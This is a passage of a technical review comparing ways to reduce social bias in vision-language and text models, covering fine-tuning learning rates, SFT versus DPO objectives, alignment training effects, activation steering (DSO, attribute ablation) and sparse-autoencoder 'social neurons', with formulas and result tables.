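The models kept their general abilities. Across three benchmarks, covering questions about images, text in images and visual reasoning, the largest drop was 0.51 points, for Qwen-VL on TextVQA. Qwen-VL's MMBench score rose by 1.45 points. In the 22-model audit, full fine-tuning lowered MMBench scores by 24% on average, although that audit used a different loss and different training settings.

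The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, probably explains much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues chose very low rates, 0.0000005 for LLaVA and 0.0000001 for Bunny. When they raised Bunny's rate to 0.000005, its MinSkew on FairFace improved from −1.07 to −0.86, but its TextVQA accuracy fell from 65.2% to 41.1%. The good benchmark scores therefore depend on reducing bias by much less than is possible.

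The training updated all of the model's weights ("full-parameter fine-tuning"), not just an adapter. According to the supplement, this suits a bias that could come from the language model, the vision encoder or both. In LLaVA-7B, plain fine-tuning of the whole model reduced MaxSkew on CMSC from 1.48 to 0.81. Training only the language part reduced it to 0.98 and training only the vision part to 1.00, so either part alone achieved over 70% of the full reduction. In PaliGemma 2, by contrast, Kavuri and colleagues found that training the vision part made the model much less accurate.

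LoRA reached 0.99, which Cheng and colleagues compare with the 0.56 of their full method, but they don't say whether the LoRA run used the weighting. If it didn't, the right comparison is 0.81, and the gap is smaller than they suggest. One full training run took only about 18 GPU-hours on A800 cards, so the main burden is memory.

### What the pictures teach

Stable Diffusion XL, the image generator behind CMSC, has stereotypes of its own. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) found in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* that most of the intelligent people it drew were men, most of the criminals were Black, and none of the terrorists were white. Cheng and colleagues reply that their prompts specify each person's race, gender and age, and that filtering balances the numbers. These steps control who appears in the pictures but don't address how the generator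 draws them.

Stable Diffusion XL also makes people of the same race look too similar. AlDahoul and colleagues found that nearly all the Middle Eastern men it drew had beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. The average facial similarity among its Middle Eastern faces was 0.61, and further training on varied real photographs reduced this to 0.41. A multimodal language model trained on pictures from the original version might learn not to call bearded men in traditional dress belligerent, but still judge a clean-shaven man in a suit by his race.

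Some of the labels don't match anything visible. The published prompt for an older university graduate specifies thinning grey hair, deep wrinkles, worn-out clothes and calloused hands, with no sign of a degree. The 2024 version of the same prompt also describes someone with "education limited to middle school", although the label is "university". The 2024 prompts for older people with a middle-school or high-school education specify a white man, whatever group the picture is supposed to show.

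The published version lists more careful prompts, but it isn't clear that these prompts produced the pictures. Both versions report the same number of training and test images, the same image-quality scores, and the same bias scores, to four decimal places, for the original models. New pictures would almost certainly have changed some of these numbers.

A photograph can show a wrench or a chef's uniform, but it can't show whether a stranger is "belligerent" or a "good student", and better prompts would not change that. The test question makes this worse by asking for a judgement based on race, gender and age, so a cautious model that declined to answer would not be following the instructions. Training on labels like "belligerent" can teach a model to apply them equally often to people of every race, when it should preferably say that it can't tell from a photograph.

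## How does the choice of training objective change the bias?

Two models trained on the same data can end up with different biases if their training objectives differ. Some debiasing objectives would not produce a fair model even if training succeeded completely. The controlled comparisons of debiasing objectives below all use text-only models, so they are indirect evidence about models that also read images.

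### Pretraining objectives

A vision encoder's biases depend on its training objective as well as its training images. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) compared six vision transformers, the kind of network LLaVA uses as its encoder. Three were trained with discriminative objectives, which teach a network to produce similar vectors for altered versions of the same picture, and three with generative objectives, which teach it to fill in missing parts of a picture.

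The team measured bias with the image embedding association test. For a picture *w*, the test calculates how much closer its vector lies to one set of pictures, *A*, than to another set, *B*. It then compares the average for one group of people, *X*, with the average for another, *Y*:

$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b), \qquad d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{t \in X \cup Y}\, s(t)}$$

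The table gives *d* for three of the 15 comparisons. A positive *d* means that the first group, *X*, lies closer to the first set of pictures, *A*. For example, if *X* and *Y* are men and women, and *A* and *B* are career and family scenes, a positive *d* means that pictures of men lie closer to career scenes.

| Model | Objective | Men / women, career / family | European / Native Americans, pleasant / unpleasant | White / Black people, tools / weapons |
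|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Discriminative | 0.38 | 0.84 | −0.88 |
| MoCo | Discriminative | 1.41 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| MSN | Discriminative | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| BEiT | Generative | 0.65 | 0.28 | −1.58 |
| iGPT | Generative | 0.22 | −1.32 | −1.11 |
| MAE | Generative | 0.59 | −1.15 | −1.30 |

All six models link men with careers, which suggests that this association comes from the pictures. But DINO places European Americans closer to pleasant things than Native Americans, while MAE does the opposite, although both learned from ImageNet-21k. (The paper's own example contrasts MAE with MoCo, but those two have the same sign in its results, and MoCo learned from a smaller dataset.)

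The discriminative models had fewer significant biases than the generative ones. The two groups differed less in the size of their biases. Ignoring direction, the average effect over all 15 tests was 0.62 for the discriminative models and 0.73 for the generative ones. With only three models in each group, this is weak evidence for preferring one kind of objective.

The models also responded differently to balanced data. Brinkmann and colleagues edited pictures to swap the person's gender, added 159,393 of them to the 1.28 million in ImageNet-1k, and trained MoCo and MAE from scratch. The gender effect fell from 1.25 to 1.04 in MoCo but rose from 0.50 to 0.55 in MAE. MAE's accuracy on a simple object-recognition test also dropped from 82.9% to 71.2%.

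Balancing the pictures used to train a multimodal language model's encoder may not change the encoder's biases in the expected direction. The study doesn't show that the pretraining objective changes the final answers, because none of its six models was connected to a language model. None of them learned by matching pictures with captions either, as LLaVA's encoder did. A direct test would attach the same language model to encoders that differ only in their pretraining objective.

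### Predicting a label, or making "yes" and "no" equal

Cheng and colleagues train models to predict the correct label for a picture. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each label equals that label's frequency among training pictures that look the same. If every man in a nurse's uniform has the label "nurse", a perfectly trained model always gives such men that label. If nothing in the picture shows whether someone is a good or a bad student, and the data are balanced, the model gives both labels the same probability for everyone.

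This target therefore preserves the model's ability to recognise things and removes group differences where the picture gives no evidence. It works only if the pictures are balanced in every visible detail, because a perfect model would also learn any stereotypes that the image generator drew. The Social Fairness Loss, which gives more weight to neglected groups, changes the best prediction only for ambiguous pictures. When all the pictures that look alike have the same label, that label is the best prediction under any weighting.

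*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* audits 22 models and uses a training target of 0.5 probability for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". A model that met this target exactly would in effect answer at random when asked whether a stranger is honest. It would treat men and women alike but never say "unsure". A model that is certain of "unsure" has a loss of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as a model that is certain of "yes".

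A model whose probabilities are very close to the target can still discriminate. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.501 for men and 0.499 for women, and "no" the remaining probability. If it always outputs its most likely answer, it says "yes" about every man and "no" about every woman.

A model could also lower its loss through a shortcut that could damage other abilities. The audit shuffled the options, so "yes" might be A in one prompt and C in another. A model that ignored what the options said and gave A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each would have a loss of 1/3, well below the loss of 1 for a confident model. It could learn to do this without using the picture or the question. In the team's examples from LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, the three options had similar probabilities after fine-tuning or prompt tuning, and the team suspects that training had partly equalised the letters regardless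 of their meaning. If the model did the same on ordinary questions, it would do worse on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMBench.

The training target could therefore explain some of the audit's large capability losses, which Cheng and colleagues' models avoided. But it can't explain the whole difference, because full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompt tuning shared one target in the audit and damaged capabilities by very different amounts. Cheng and colleagues also badly damaged Bunny's ability to read text in images when they raised its learning rate, even though they kept the label target.

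The two studies also used different models, pictures and learning rates, and updated different parts of the model. Separating these causes would require training one model on the same pictures with each target and comparing capability at the same reduction in bias.

### Imitating an answer, or preferring it to another

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate supplied answers. For an image *v*, a question *x* and an answer *y*, it minimises

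$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where *π*_θ is the probability under the model in training. Label prediction is a special case with very short answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, a preferred one *y*_w and a rejected one *y*_l. For each answer, it measures the change Δ in log probability since the start of training, using a frozen copy of the original model, *π*_ref:

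$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid v, x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v, x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The function *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, even if both probabilities fall. For example, if the preferred answer drops from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 80% to 1%, the loss falls, although 89% of the probability now goes to answers that nobody evaluated. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, add a second term that rewards raising the preferred answer's own probability.

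The two objectives react very differently to balanced data. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, *a* and *b*, and that a fraction *q* of the training examples favours *a*. SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives *a* the probability *q*, whatever it believed before. For DPO, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

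When the examples are balanced, *q*/(1 − *q*) is 1, so the model keeps its original preference. The exponent magnifies any imbalance. The table shows both cases for a model that initially gives the stereotyped answer 80% of the time, with *β* = 0.1.

| Examples favouring the counter-stereotype | Stereotyped answer after perfect SFT | Stereotyped answer after perfect DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
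| 55% | 45% | 35% |
| 60% | 40% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Real training stops before it reaches these values, but an experiment on political and religious opinions found the same pattern. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They trained text-only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers to these questions, varying the share that followed one group from 0% to 100%.

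One experiment used eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from almost never to almost always siding with the Democrats, to test whether further training could remove a preference. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every version back to the middle. DPO on balanced data changed them little, and the most extreme versions needed a clear majority of examples favouring the other side to reach the middle. Similarly, the formula implies that at *β* = 0.1, a model that gives one answer 99% of the time needs about 61% of its training pairs to favour the other before it gives both equally often.

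SFT resets a preference more predictably, but it can also exaggerate an imbalance in the data. On questions the training data covered, SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO all produced models more one-sided than their training data. Always choosing the most likely answer can cause this, because it turns a 60% preference into 100%. But the pattern also appeared in the models' full probabilities, so that can't be the only cause.

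GRPO samples several answers to a question and makes the better-rated ones more likely. Training sequences that ended with GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least. But from some starting points, no mixture of data could restore balance when the sequence included GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has little to learn from once nearly all its samples agree, because they then receive the same reward.

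A preference that a model acquires late may also be easier to reverse. Among models that ended up favouring Republicans, an intervention called Override, applied while the model ran, had a flip rate of 2% for those that had leaned that way since the first stage of training and 10% for those that were neutral after that stage. This result concerns political opinions rather than stereotypes about people in pictures, but debiasing could be similarly fragile if it happens only in the last stage of training.

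### SFT and DPO on stereotypes

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* compares SFT and DPO on Llama 3 8B, a text-only model. The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The original model scored 67.7. Under SFT, the score stalled and rarely dropped below 50. Under DPO, it kept falling and could drop below 50, at which point the model favoured the reverse stereotypes. The paper concludes that DPO can reach the ideal score but needs precise settings to stop there.

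Much of this difference probably comes from the data. The SFT run used equal numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. The loss on such data is lowest when the model has no preference, so going below 50 would not have reduced it. The DPO pairs always favoured the counter-stereotype, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the model favours the counter-stereotype more strongly.

Another result in the same paper supports this reading. When the team trained Mistral-7B only on counter-stereotyped text, a form of counterfactual data augmentation, its score fell from 65.2 to 47.6, slightly past the ideal of 50. The team's method avoids large reversals by swapping the roles of the two kinds of sentence whenever the score for a type of bias drops below 50, and it brought Llama 3 8B to 51.7.

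Xu, He and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of text models in *BiasFreeBench*. They trained each model on short contexts, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. For "The physicist was getting ready to go to work", the stereotyped continuation describes an older white man and the counter-stereotyped one describes a young woman. SFT trained the models to imitate the counter-stereotyped continuation, and DPO also penalised the stereotyped one.

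Bias was then measured with two tests. BBQ contains questions that can't be answered from the context, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is more productive. FairMT-Bench checks the last answer in a five-turn conversation. The table gives the percentage of answers that count as free of bias.

| Model | BBQ: original | SFT | DPO | FairMT-Bench: original | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
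| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 53.9 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 53.5 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 40.3 | 45.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 83.3 |

DPO beat SFT in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and neither changed accuracy on two tests of reading and reasoning by more than two points. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO learns more because it trains on examples of what to avoid as well as what to say. But the gains are modest. On BBQ, DPO raised the average score from 54.8 to 58.0, and SFT lowered it to 51.4.

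The BBQ score also can't detect overshooting, because it counts both "cannot tell" and the counter-stereotyped answer as correct. A model that picked one of the two people at random would score 50, and a model that reversed every stereotype would score 100. The team's training data push models towards reversal, since a model that learned the data perfectly would describe every physicist as a woman.

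DPO also generalised better to kinds of bias missing from the training data. DPO on gender examples alone worked about as well as DPO on all types, while SFT did best with the full range. The team suspects that the gender examples were of higher quality. Most of these runs improved Llama-3.1-8B, but nearly all made Qwen2.5-7B worse.

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* tested DPO on InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The team generated two captions for each of 1,045 single-person photographs, one from a neutral prompt and one from a prompt that mentioned a possible disability. If a language model judged that the second caption speculated, stereotyped or focused on deficits, the caption from the neutral prompt became the preferred answer. The paper reports that DPO reduced speculation more than a written instruction did, and completely removed stereotyping and deficit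 framing.

The second claim is less impressive than it sounds. In the main audit, the untrained models showed stereotyping or deficit framing in at most 2.2% of captions, and the instruction alone reduced both to zero. Speculation was more common, at 25% and 31%, and the instruction cut it to 2% and 5%. The experiment had no SFT run, so it can't show whether the gain came from the DPO objective or from further training on neutral captions. A perfectly trained model would also ignore any mention of a disability when describing the picture, which could leave out information the user wanted.

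### What general alignment training does

Developers train models on human preferences mainly to make them helpful and safe, and any effect on social bias is usually a by-product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically trains a reward model on people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the 22-model audit, the results for LLaVA-RLHF do not consistently show that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces gender bias. Compared with related LLaVA-1.5 models, the larger version was more biased on occupations, while the smaller version was less biased on skills. The larger version also showed significant bias on 90% of personality traits, among the highest rates in the audit.

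In Xu and colleagues' tests, Safe RLHF, which uses separate reward models for helpfulness and harm, lowered text models' bias-free scores in seven of eight comparisons. Mistral's score fell from 81.2 to 47.3 on BBQ and from 73.3 to 40.1 on FairMT-Bench. Only Llama's score on FairMT-Bench rose, from 76.8 to 88.7. The models said "cannot tell" less often, and the team suspects that the reward for helpfulness made them more decisive, which on BBQ's unanswerable questions means guessing about a person.

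Alignment training can also leave less obvious biases nearly untouched. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied whether Llama 3 8B judges speakers by their dialect. They showed the model a tweet in African American English or its translation into Standard American English, followed by "He is", and recorded the probability of words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The association score for a word *t* is the average log ratio over *N* pairs of tweets:

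$$q(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(t \mid \text{African American English}_i)}{p(t \mid \text{Standard American English}_i)}$$

If a word has a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, the log ratio is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Neither version mentions race, so the test measures covert bias. Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English.

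The team trained the model with DPO and two other preference methods, ORPO and RLOO, mostly on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. The overall pattern was similar with all three. DPO raised trait scores by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so nearly every trait moved towards African American English by a similar amount. After SFT, DPO changed the average by only 0.053. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT "calcifies" biases, but a model that already answers well may simply change less during DPO.

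Using more African American English in the preference data shifted the scores slightly but did not remove the pattern. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3, which had far more training, had a flatter pattern but associated most traits with Standard American English. Explicit bias, measured by naming racial groups, changed more easily.

These results show that general preference training doesn't remove covert bias as a side effect. The training data had another purpose, so the results don't show whether DPO would fail with pairs written to target dialect bias. The experiments also used LoRA, so full fine-tuning might have changed the biases more.

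The team tested one multimodal model, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, without training it. Given only text, it linked extreme traits with African American English, much as Llama 3 did. Given photographs of Black and white people with text in Standard American English, it linked extreme traits with white people. A text-only test could therefore give a misleading picture of how the same model handles images.

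### Language bias from training

"Language bias" in Chen and Li's work means that a model relies on text when it should look at the picture. They tracked two quantities while training LLaVA-1.5-7B:

$$\mathcal{R} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid v, x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v, x), \qquad \mathcal{B} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\mathcal{R}$ measures the model's improvement at predicting the training answer with the picture, and $\mathcal{B}$ measures its improvement at predicting the same answer without the picture. During instruction tuning (SFT on images, questions and answers), the two rose almost identically. During DPO, $\mathcal{B}$ was larger for preferred answers.

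The difference $\mathcal{R} - \mathcal{B}$ shows how much the picture's contribution has changed. Suppose an answer initially has a log probability of −20 with the picture and −30 without it, so the picture adds 10. After training, the values are −10 and −18. The model predicts the answer better in both cases, but the picture now adds only 8. If the two gains are equal, as in instruction tuning, the picture helps as much as before. Some of the gain without the picture is harmless, because a model has to learn the style and format of good answers.

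Chen and Li test two remedies. During instruction tuning, they penalise changes in the text-only probability in either direction, and during DPO they push that probability down. On one benchmark, the DPO penalty reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of hallucination (describing things that aren't in the picture) to 43%, compared with 54% for DPO with their extra term and 59% for the original model. In a human evaluation of 100 pictures, ordinary DPO reduced mentions of objects that weren't there but increased most other errors, such as wrong numbers and actions.

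Language bias can cause social bias. A model that writes "he" for every surgeon is following text patterns instead of using the image. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* proposes a similar explanation for its results, in which the word "disability" in the prompt activates stereotypes that override the image. The team has not yet tested this by checking which parts of the image the models use.

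But a model can also discriminate by using the picture, as when it is shown a man and a woman dressed as doctors and picks the man. Increasing its attention to faces could make this worse. Chen and Li didn't measure social bias, so their remedies may or may not reduce it. Language bias can also hide social bias from counterfactual tests, because a model that doesn't use the picture gives the same answer for everyone.

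## Can bias be reduced by editing a frozen model's internal activity?

Activation steering can reduce bias in a multimodal language model without changing its weights. A small piece of added code edits the model's internal vectors while it runs, so a developer can turn the edit up, down or off for each request. In the most thoroughly tested method, the strongest edits cut gender bias by 23% to 66% in five models, but some became much worse at recognising people's jobs.

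Many steering methods use an edit of the form

$$\hat{h} = h + \lambda\,(a \odot h + b)$$

where *h* is an internal vector, *a* rescales each of its numbers separately, *b* shifts them, and *λ* sets the strength. Suppose one number in *h* is 2.0, with −0.25 as its entry in *a* and 0.1 as its entry in *b*. At full strength it becomes 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, and at a strength of 0.2 it becomes 1.92. GGSS, which Sun and colleagues apply to visual tokens, is a form of steering too, but it stops at the entrance to the language model. Other methods reach further inside.

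### Removing one direction everywhere

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual. *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024) removed a single direction from this vector in every layer of LLaVA-1.5 to try to stop the model from commenting unprompted on people's race or body type.

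To find the direction for race, they showed LLaVA 500 generated pictures of people and asked for the race of the person in each. They recorded the model's internal vectors as it was about to answer, then did the same for 2,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's instruction data that didn't mention race. The direction *u* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, and the edit removes whatever part of the residual *r* lies along it:

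$$u = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{race}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{race}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}} \rVert}, \qquad r' = r - u u^{\top} r$$

This is the same projection that Chuang and colleagues use on CLIP's text vectors, but with only one direction. Each of LLaVA's 32 layers gave a candidate direction, and the team chose one by checking its effect on five examples by hand. The two sets of examples used to find the direction differed in their pictures and questions as well as in whether they concerned race, so the direction probably reflects more than race.

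The team tested the edit on 1,096 real photographs with five open-ended prompts, such as a request for a detailed description or a backstory. Mentions of race fell by 65% according to a count of word pairs and by 57% according to GPT-4o. An estimate corrected with human labels was 62%, plus or minus 29 points. GPT-4o judged that 64.5% of the texts matched their pictures before the edit and 64.3% did afterwards.

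That check mainly catches details that aren't in the picture, so a caption that leaves out a person's job would still pass. The team's next paper, *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024), suggests that this happened. The team counted how often the model correctly named the person's occupation. On generated pictures, steered LLaVA did so 13% to 30% less often, depending on the attribute they removed, with the largest drop for race. Llama 3.2 Vision also named fewer occupations on these pictures, but on real photographs from the FACET dataset it named about 40% more after the team removed age or gender.

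The second paper also shows how much the measured benefit depends on the attribute and the counting method. GPT-4o counted 80% fewer mentions of race in LLaVA's texts about generated pictures. When the team removed gender from Llama on FACET, GPT-4o's count rose from 2,169 to 2,800 mentions per 1,000 answers, but the word-pair count fell from 329 to 120.

A newer version of the method finds the direction from the user's own picture, without a set of examples. It makes one small change to every visual token to raise the scores of words about the attribute, then uses the resulting difference in the model's internal vectors as the direction. This version had little effect on LLaVA. On generated pictures, GPT-4o counted 257 mentions of race per 1,000 LLaVA answers, up from 235 before the edit, compared with 46 for the version based on examples.

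A model can stop mentioning race and still describe one group less favourably than another. The team therefore counted negative texts for each racial group. In LLaVA, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest counts was 20 negative texts per 1,000 before steering, 14 with the example-based direction and 11 with the newer one. In Llama, the gap fell from 41 to 29 with the example-based direction but rose to 49 with the newer one.

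### Rewarding balance across many answers

If a picture shows a man and a woman who are both dressed as doctors, either is an acceptable answer to "Who is the doctor?" Bias appears only when a model picks the man much more often than the woman over many such pictures. Standard steering methods are hard to apply here because they need separate examples of good and bad behaviour, and no single answer is an example of balance.

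Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two such methods. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the difference between a model's average internal vectors with and without a behaviour and adds it to the residual stream. Inference-time intervention (ITI) makes a similar adjustment to selected attention heads. For both methods, the team contrasted stereotyped answers with counter-stereotyped ones. Steering away from stereotyped answers therefore steers the model towards counter-stereotyped ones, which can leave it biased in the opposite direction.

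Direct Steering Optimization (DSO) rewards each of the model's answers according to its other answers about the same occupation. If most answers about doctors are currently stereotyped, each stereotyped answer receives −1 and every other answer receives +1. If 65% are stereotyped, the average reward is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. If training overshoots and the share drops to 40%, counter-stereotyped answers become the majority and receive −1 instead, so the average is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. The average reward always equals minus the size of the gap between the two shares, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the model gives both kinds of answer equally often. Raising the reward therefore lowers the per-occupation bias, provided every occupation has the same number of examples.

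This calculation assumes that every answer names one of the two people. Under the formula, an answer that names neither also earns +1 because it doesn't match the majority, so training could encourage a model to avoid the question.

DSO learns the vectors *a* and *b* for the normalisation layers, which bring internal vectors to a standard scale before the next calculation. It solves

$$\max_{a,b}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \alpha\big(\lVert a\rVert_1 + \lVert b\rVert_1\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{steered}} \,\Vert\, \pi) \le \delta$$

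The sparsity penalty on the size of *a* and *b* pushes their entries towards zero, so that steering changes neurons only when doing so brings a benefit. Steering only 60% of the neurons in the normalisation layers reduced bias almost as much as steering all of them. These interventions amount to less than 0.005% of the model's parameters.

The KL condition limits the divergence between the steered model's answer probabilities and the original's to *δ*. The average score on another task can then provably change by at most *σ*√(2*δ*), where *σ* measures how widely the score varies. For accuracy, *σ* can be 0.5, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. However, the team did not enforce any limit during training, because bias kept falling as the divergence grew, in one case up to 64. Users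 control the damage to other tasks afterwards by choosing a lower *λ*.

Training made one pass over only 600 ambiguous examples. The table gives the results on pairs of generated pictures, where bias is the average stereotype gap per occupation and accuracy is measured on pairs in which only one person has the job in question. At the moderate strength, accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, stays within one standard error of the original.

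| Model | Original bias | CAA | ITI | DSO, moderate strength (*λ*) | DSO, full strength | Accuracy: original → moderate → full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7% | 31.1% | 21.8% | 22.9% (0.6) | 15.9% | 95.7% → 95.1% → 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8% | 28.5% | 29.3% | 15.4% (0.2) | 8.7% | 96.5% → 95.7% → 80.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9% | 28.2% | 27.8% | 23.5% (0.4) | 10.7% | 92.4% → 90.5% → 82.8% |
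| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5% | 30.9% | 25.1% | 19.3% (0.8) | 15.0% | 95.4% → 95.9% → 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 30.2% | 37.2% | 31.6% | 24.6% (0.4) | 23.4% | 94.8% → 94.2% → 88.0% |

The tradeoff between bias and accuracy is clearest in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Editing at a strength of 0.2 removes 40% of the bias and lowers accuracy by less than one point. Editing at full strength reduces bias to 8.7%, which may be close to what chance would produce, but the model picks the wrong person in one of every five clear cases.

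CAA raised bias in four of the five models and ITI in three, even though the team chose the strength that worked best for each. Some of these increases are within the margin of error. The clearest overshoot was in a second task, where the models chose whom to hire. CAA moved Gemma-3-12B's overall tendency from slightly stereotyped (+0.8%) to counter-stereotyped (−13.2%) and raised its per-occupation bias from 36.7% to 65.4%.

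DSO also lowered bias in all five models on the hiring task, often with a smaller loss of accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's bias fell from 23.9% to 9.1%, and its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. The loss was much larger for Gemma-3-12B when it had to identify occupations in GenderBias-VL, another set of generated pictures. DSO at full strength lowered its bias from 35.0% to 19.6%, but also lowered its accuracy on clear pairs from 96.8% to 72.5%. Its MMMU score barely changed, from 46.7% to 47.1%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the drop in accuracy.

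In Gemma-3-4B, the edit also worked with four rewordings of the training prompt. The team tested only gender, and only as two categories, because they lacked large image datasets that covered race and age well enough.

Text-only models provide some evidence of evasion. On a task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to, DSO lowered Qwen2.5-3B's bias from 60.4% to 5.9%, but the model's rate of "don't know" answers on sentences with a clear answer rose from 13.6% to 45.6%. The paper lists accuracy on these sentences as 88.5% before steering and 99.7% after. These figures must exclude the questions the model declined, because accuracy and "don't know" add up to more than 100%. On that reading, the model correctly answered about 76% of all the clear questions before steering and 54% after. The "don't know" rate rose by only seven points in Qwen2.5-7B and hardly changed in Llama-3.2-3B.

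### Switching off "social neurons"

A single number inside a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it to reduce bias can disturb other abilities. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these mixed signals with DeBiasLens, a method that adds a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of the vision encoder.

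The autoencoder turns an image vector *v* of 1,024 numbers into a longer vector *z* of 8,192 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. In simplified form, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v - b_1)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b_2$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert v - \hat{v}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few non-zero numbers. Because only about 20 entries of *z* are active at a time, each tends to specialise in something recognisable. An and colleagues call these entries neurons, although they are part of the autoencoder, not the original model.

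DeBiasLens trained the autoencoder on about 87,000 face photographs from FairFace without using the labels for gender, age or race, but it needed labels to choose the neurons. A neuron qualifies for a group if it is active in at least 90% of that group's pictures and doesn't reach that threshold for any other group. For example, a neuron that is active for 95% of women and 40% of men qualifies as a female neuron, but it wouldn't if it were active for 92% of men. For each group, DeBiasLens takes the qualifying neuron with the highest average activity in that group.

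When the model runs, DeBiasLens sets the chosen neurons to zero and rebuilds the image vector from the rest. Rebuilding loses detail, so it mixes the result with the original:

$$v' = \alpha\hat{v} + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

The team mostly used *α* = 0.6, so 40% of the vector is unedited and still contains any gender information from the original encoder.

On the questions from the 22-model audit, the method reduced the share of attributes with a significant gender difference by 40–50% in InternVL2-8B. The model's score fell by 2% on the perception part of MME and by 11% on the reasoning part. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, that share fell from 0.62 to 0.50 and the total MME score rose from 1,440 to 1,454. Using only the rebuilt vector (*α* = 1) lowered the share to 0.41 but cut the MME score to 1,152.

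LLaVA improved more on personality traits than on occupations. At the main setting, the number of traits with a significant difference fell from 14 to 11 out of 20, while the number of occupations fell from 14 to 13 out of 40. On SBBench, which tests whether a model recognises that a question can't be answered from the picture, InternVL2's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% on gender questions and from 43.1% to 47.5% on age questions.

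The gender neurons probably did not cause these improvements. In CLIP's image encoder with *α* = 1, MaxSkew for gender (multiplied by 100) was 10.5 after switching off the gender neurons and 10.6 after switching off randomly chosen ones. The original encoder scored 18.8 in a closely related test. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from passing the picture through an autoencoder trained on faces, whichever neurons are off. The choice of neurons mattered more for other attributes. Switching off race neurons reduced racial skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6 for random neurons.

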